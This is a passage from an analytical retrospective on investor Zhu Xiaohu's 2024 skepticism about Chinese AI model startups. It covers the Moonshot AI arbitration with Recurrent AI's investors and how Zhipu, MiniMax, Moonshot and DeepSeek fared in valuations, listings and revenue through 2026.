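Zhu was not a neutral judge of Yang. His partner at GSR, Zhang Yutong, had brought the firm its stake in Yang's earlier company, Recurrent AI. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI 3 billion valuation overshadowed by legal dispute* (2024), while still at GSR she also played a central part in Moonshot's February 2024 funding round, reportedly by helping to bring in Alibaba. That round raised more than $1 billion a few weeks before Zhu explained why he was backing no Chinese model startup.

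*GSR Ventures Partner Responds to Arbitration Over Moonshot AI Spin-Off* (Sun, 2024) reported Zhu's later claims that Moonshot had begun as a project inside Recurrent AI, which developed it for more than two years, and that Recurrent's investors had received 9.5% of the new company. If these claims are right, GSR probably had a small indirect interest in Moonshot when Zhu gave his interview. At the February valuation of $2.5 billion, 9.5% would have been worth about $240 million to all of Recurrent's investors, before dilution from new shares. GSR would then have gained from Moonshot's success, which makes Zhu's doubts about Yang's business harder to dismiss as self-serving, though he also had a complaint about how Yang had left.

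In November 2024, GSR and other investors in Recurrent AI took that complaint to Hong Kong, where they applied for arbitration against Yang and Zhang Yutao, Moonshot's co-founder and chief technology officer. They alleged that the two had started Moonshot and raised money for it before obtaining the required waivers from Recurrent's investors. TechNode counted five of Recurrent's seven investors among the applicants, while Pandaily's *Moonshot AI Responds to Founder Yang Zhilin Being Taken to Arbitration* also included Recurrent AI itself. The founders' lawyer, David Morrison, replied that the case had no legal or factual basis, and TMTPost's *Moonshot AI Faces Arbitration by Former Investors, Defense Lawyer to File Counterclaim* (2024) reported that the founders would counterclaim.

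On 5 December Zhu wrote on WeChat that he was willing to drop the claims against Yang and the founding team, but he accused his former partner Zhang Yutong of breaching her fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to put the interests of GSR's investors and Recurrent's shareholders ahead of her own. He alleged that she had concealed 9 million free shares in Moonshot, or 14% of the company, and that GSR had dismissed her for it. Recurrent's board had approved the spin-off in January 2024, after a delay of more than half a year, and Zhu argued that her conflict of interest might make the approval invalid.

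These are Zhu's allegations. Yang defended Zhang Yutong, saying the shares were compensation for her long-term contributions as a co-founder. Earlier reports had said she left GSR for personal career reasons. By mid-December, she had made no public statement about the accusation.

The two sides had not settled by late February 2025. TechNode's *Moonshot arbitration case advances amid ongoing disputes* (2025) reports that both had paid their fees to the Hong Kong International Arbitration Centre and that the tribunal had been formed. Yang had offered to give up some of his shares, but fewer than the investors wanted. Those shares have since become much more valuable. Sacra's *Moonshot AI* reports a valuation of about $50 billion for October 2026, which makes each 1% of the company worth about $500 million.

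## How the claims fared and what Zhu said later

Zhu made his doubts about exits more specific after the interview. In June 2024 he predicted that no independent large-model company would exist in five years, and in August he said that the best outcome for the Six Tigers was a sale to a big company. DoNews quotes both forecasts in a September 2026 retrospective taken from the outlet Zimubang (字母榜). The five-year forecast runs until mid-2029, but the sale forecast has already proved wrong.

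### The exits

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in the same week of January 2026. Zhipu was worth HK$52.8 billion at its issue price, according to *同为大模型，为何智谱万亿，Minimax却腰斩？* (2026) from the business site Huxiu (虎嗅). It passed HK$1 trillion on 22 June, when its shares rose by as much as 42%. The magazine China Entrepreneur puts its peak at HK$1.33 trillion, compared with yearly revenue of about 700 million yuan. By 23 August Zhipu had fallen more than 60% from its peak, and MiniMax more than 80%.

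Moonshot stayed private and raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of over $20 billion, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026). An earlier round had valued it at $4.3 billion. DoNews dates that round to 2026 and Sacra to January 2025, so the increase took either a few months or more than a year.

| Company | Date in 2026 | Reported value | Roughly, in US dollars | Source |
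|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 8 January | HK$52.8 billion | $6.8 billion | Huxiu |
| Zhipu | 22 June | HK$1 trillion | $128 billion | Huxiu |
| Zhipu | September | HK$360 billion | $46 billion | DoNews |
| MiniMax | September | HK$100 billion | $13 billion | DoNews |
| DeepSeek | June | 400 billion yuan | $59 billion | DoNews |
| Moonshot | May | $20 billion | $20 billion | Sacra |
| Moonshot | July | $35 billion | $35 billion | Sacra |
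| Moonshot | October | $50 billion | $50 billion | Sacra |

The share prices of the two listed companies, Zhipu and MiniMax, can change sharply within a morning. On 2 December Zhipu rose 4% and then fell more than 10%, according to 东方财富网's *港股大模型股冲高回落 智谱跌超10%* (2026). Two days later Zhipu was up 20% and MiniMax 48%, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026).

Zhu got the exit price wrong in his calculation. Moonshot's October valuation was twenty times that of its February 2024 round, although new shares issued since then will have reduced the early investors' stakes.

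Zhu was more accurate about how many would last. By March 2025, 01.AI was building its business on DeepSeek's models, according to its account of Kai-Fu Lee's Bloomberg interview, and Baichuan had also retreated from general-purpose models. In May 2026, Securities Times named Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and DeepSeek as China's five strongest model companies. StepFun has since completed what DoNews calls a pre-IPO round and is reportedly seeking a listing. So two of the six gave up the business Zhu doubted, and the other four raised money from public or private investors without selling themselves to a big company.

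For the forecast about 2029 to come true, those four and DeepSeek would all have to sell, close or change their business in about two and a half years. Whether it does depends largely on what Zhu meant by "independent". Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan all own shares in Moonshot, but their minority stakes don't give them control. Going public doesn't guarantee that a company will remain a leader, either. Securities Times recalls the "four AI dragons" of the previous boom, SenseTime, CloudWalk, Yitu and Megvii. SenseTime and CloudWalk went public, and then ChatGPT brought new companies to prominence.

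### Paper gains and profits

DoNews cites an estimate that Meituan's investment in one of Zhipu's later private rounds had returned 428% at the closing price on 4 September 2026. The same source put Alibaba's paper gains from the year's AI, chip and robot listings at about 168.7 billion yuan and Tencent's at 52.4 billion. Those totals cover far more than model companies, but gains of this size are why people began asking Zhu what he had missed.

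Much of this money was hard to turn into cash. In June less than a tenth of either company's shares could be traded, so a fairly small number of buyers set the price for all the rest. Huxiu expected MiniMax's tradable share to rise to about 46% when sale restrictions expired in July, and to 65% after a second expiry in October. It thought many of the holders were financial investors who would want to sell. Zhipu's tradable share would stay below 10%, and the largest shareholder newly allowed to sell had state backing and little desire to do so. An early investor in MiniMax may well have cashed out by December. DeepSeek's outside investors, who came in this year, agreed to wait five years before selling.

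In June, Zhipu and MiniMax were still losing money, and Huxiu put Zhipu's market value at about 500 times its annualised sales, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 22 for Anthropic. Huxiu estimated that even if Zhipu's sales doubled every year, the company would need five or six years to justify that valuation. Anthropic was the only model company DoNews could name that public reports showed making a profit, and Fortune reported in November that Anthropic had returned to an operating loss in the third quarter.

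Sales, however, plainly show that the model companies have use cases. Zhipu earned 534 million yuan in 2025 from installing models on the premises of companies and government bodies, twice as much as the year before, and 190 million from its cloud service, nearly four times as much. MiniMax made 73% of its revenue abroad, mostly from consumer products. Sacra estimates that Moonshot's annualised revenue rose from $200 million in April 2026 to $1 billion in August. Zhu more or less conceded the point in September, when he told Tencent News that model companies concentrating on coding or video had increased their revenue very quickly.

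Annualised revenue needs some care because it multiplies a recent month by twelve. Sacra estimates that DeepSeek's annualised revenue reached $1 billion in September, but its actual revenue for the first seven months of 2026 was 475 million yuan, about $71 million. In a purported transcript of a meeting in May, Liang Wenfeng tells investors that $1 billion a year would cover all the company's costs, including research. Huxiu published the transcript with a warning that DeepSeek had not confirmed it. If Sacra's estimate and the cost figure in the transcript are both right, DeepSeek may already be near break-even, unless it has spent its new money on more chips and people.

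### Whether the companies were interchangeable

The events of 2026 partly support Zhu's claim that the startups were too similar. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the technical lead among Chinese developers passed from DeepSeek in April to Zhipu in June and Moonshot in July. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, about a month after Zhipu had taken the lead, Zhipu's shares fell almost 30% in a day.

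Customers did not treat the models as identical, though. Moonshot charged $15 for a million tokens of K3's output, against $4.40 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. Zhipu raised its prices by 83% and usage still grew fivefold. MiniMax raised the price of its M3 model but had to halve it a week later, which is much closer to the business Zhu described. The shortage of computing power was still holding prices up, however, and events in the spring hinted at what might follow it. When DeepSeek V4's low prices appeared, MiniMax's share price halved and Zhipu's fell 9% in one day, according to 虎嗅's *DeepSeek融资，改写所有人的估值* (2026).

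Zhipu also had some luck that neither Zhu nor Yang had allowed for in 2024. In mid-June, customers outside the United States temporarily lost access to Anthropic's best models, and Zhipu opened GLM-5.2 to everyone, saying that nobody should be able to withdraw frontier intelligence at will. A Chinese model that was somewhat worse than an American one became valuable because no foreign government could switch it off. China Entrepreneur argues that the Chinese stock market as a whole now values the "necessity" of a company's position more than assured growth, and that state funds have replaced foreign ones as the most influential investors. Zhu judged the startups by what customers would pay, which was only part of what the market came to value.

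Zhu's forecast about open models has held up best. Yang had told Zhang that they were unlikely to catch up with closed ones, but his company, Moonshot, later released K3 as an open model. Moonshot said K3 performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, and it came first in Arena.AI's independent ranking. The slowdown in technical progress that Zhu had counted on is less clear. Yan Qianhang of the venture firm FreeS Fund said in July that he had not seen a leap like OpenAI's o1, the first well-known reasoning model, for some time, but that models kept getting better at real work. Open models therefore seem to have narrowed the gap while closed models were still improving.

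K3 is an odd example of cheap copying, however. Gordon puts it at 2.7 trillion parameters, the most of any open model at the time, and Moonshot raised billions of dollars in the months around its release. Although K3 is open, Sacra reports that a company selling access to it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once the company's revenue passes $20 million a year. In September Anthropic accused Moonshot of training its software on answers from Claude, which Moonshot had not publicly addressed at the time. If the accusation is true, it would help explain how a follower can spend so much less than a leader.

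### DeepSeek and the fear of missing out

The clearest support for Zhu's remark about fear is DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in June 2026. DeepSeek had relied on money from Liang's hedge fund and had long refused investors. The round raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), according to 腾讯科技's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*. Liang put in 20 billion himself, Tencent 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and NetEase, JD.com and the venture firm IDG Capital 3 billion each.

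The outside investors had to put their money into partnerships that Liang managed, and got no votes, except for a state AI fund that became a direct shareholder. IT Juzi, a Chinese data company that tracks startup funding, thought the investors saw a stake as an admission ticket they had to own, and that they were already paying for much of DeepSeek's future success.

DeepSeek soon began a second funding round, at a reported valuation of about 500 billion yuan. The magazine Caijing found middlemen selling nonexistent places in the round. Some claimed to be childhood friends or relatives of Liang. The middlemen asked for fees of 18% to 37%, and one wanted 5 million yuan just for a meeting. An investor whom Caijing calls Tan Jia kept getting offers of existing DeepSeek shares, though he knew Liang was the only person who had any. He still wanted to invest, because he believed that if any Chinese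 company reached AGI, it would be DeepSeek.

Other investors describe something similar. Yan chose fear of missing out as his first keyword for the first half of 2026, and his colleague Liu Pengqi had seen valuations change within a week and companies run three funding rounds at once. Zhu was right that many investors feared missing out, at least by 2026. But those who feared missing out in 2024 and bought shares in Moonshot have so far done much better than he has.

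### What Zhu changed his mind about

DeepSeek also changed Zhu's views. In February 2025, in his second long conversation with Zhang Xiaojun, he said that DeepSeek was "close to making me believe in AGI" and talked about whether AI might become conscious. He said he would certainly invest, at any price, if the company ever raised money. DoNews dates the promise to March 2025, and one later account puts his whole change of mind at the end of that year, but he was already saying these things in February.

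Zhu had changed his mind about only one company, DeepSeek. TMTPost reported that at the Zhongguancun Forum that spring he still advised startups not to train their own foundation models. This was consistent with his view of DeepSeek, which was unlike the other model companies and not then for sale. When it came up for sale, at about 400 billion yuan, he said the valuation was "beyond our range" and meant nothing to his fund. At that price, $10 million would have bought less than 0.02% of DeepSeek, with no vote and no exit until 2031. His decision makes sense for an investor with his habits, but it contradicts his statement about "any price". It is also unclear whether Liang would have let him invest. An investor told Caijing that people outside a small circle had no access to the deal.

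He has also revised his view of AI valuations. Late in 2025 he told Zhang that he saw no AI bubble for at least three years. In September 2026 he told Tencent News that some companies were in a bubble but the industry as a whole was not, because data centre operators sold all the capacity they could build. He called valuations above a trillion "definitely" a bubble, without naming a company or a currency. He thought the boom would end when revenue stopped growing quickly. He had some doubts, because he estimated the worldwide market for writing code at $200 billion to $300 billion, which could not justify spending $1 trillion a year on data centres and chips unless another market followed.

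Early in 2026 Zhu predicted that investors would stop paying for stories that year and start paying for results. By September he felt events were proving him right, citing technology companies whose shares fell when they announced more spending. Zhipu's rise to HK$1.33 trillion in the middle of that year is hard to fit into this account, though its later fall fits better.

Zhu's newest forecast is that 2026 is perhaps "the last year" of foundation models and that 2027 will need "a new story". DoNews explains that he was thinking of the stock market's appetite for novelty, not repeating his 2024 prediction that the companies would disappear. He thinks there will be little left to tell once Anthropic and the Chinese developers have listed. Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027, and DeepSeek is aiming for a mainland listing the same year, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek冲刺IPO，“AI四小强”的估值都要重算了*,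 which cites Bloomberg. How investors receive these listings should show whether they have tired of the story.

He now expects AI applications to take off in 2027 instead. He had been recommending applications since 2023, and his explanation for the delay resembles what Yang told him through Zhang. He said earlier models could chat but were not reliable enough to do real work, while today's are, and models slightly behind the best have become cheap enough to use widely. If applications had to wait for better models, someone had to pay to train them, and in China that included the companies he declined to back.

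### The retrospectives and Zhu's reply

Zimubang concludes that Zhu was wrong about the returns. It rejects the idea that this can't be judged until 2029, because other investors already have gains, if only on paper. It still defends his questions about who would pay and when, both as business sense and as a duty to the people whose money he manages, but it finds that his method does not suit AI at its present stage. A 2026 retrospective by the Chinese outlet Xiangxianzhi (象先志) also finds that he missed the returns and defends part of his reasoning.

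Zhu answers that it is "unrealistic" to expect to catch every opportunity. He says that thinking about how an industry will end keeps him out of bubbles but is also bound to make him miss things. Zimubang adds that Lu Qi, a technologist and startup investor who had been explaining the promise of large models to founders, does not appear among the early backers of any of the Six Tigers, and that ByteDance also missed these investments.

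Zhu rejected the whole group of model startups, so that answer is weaker than it would be if he had merely picked the wrong ones. He also had better access than most, because he knew several of the founders. An investor who couldn't guess the winner could have put equal sums into six model startups in early 2024, including Moonshot, and would be ahead on paper today even if the other five had failed. Zhu applied the same rule to humanoid robots in 2025, and Galaxea, one of the companies he left, is now reportedly preparing to list.

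Zhu is easier to defend as the manager of a small fund. He could not have bought into all six companies with cheques of the size he prefers. Baichuan, whose founder he did talk to, is one of the two that dropped out. GSR may own a little of Moonshot through Recurrent AI, depending on how the arbitration ended. Zhu's old method also still works in some cases. Xiaohongshu now makes about $3 billion a year in profit, according to China Entrepreneur, and may be worth as much as $70 billion. That is about 23 times its earnings, a valuation he could have justified to his investors even by his 2024 standards.
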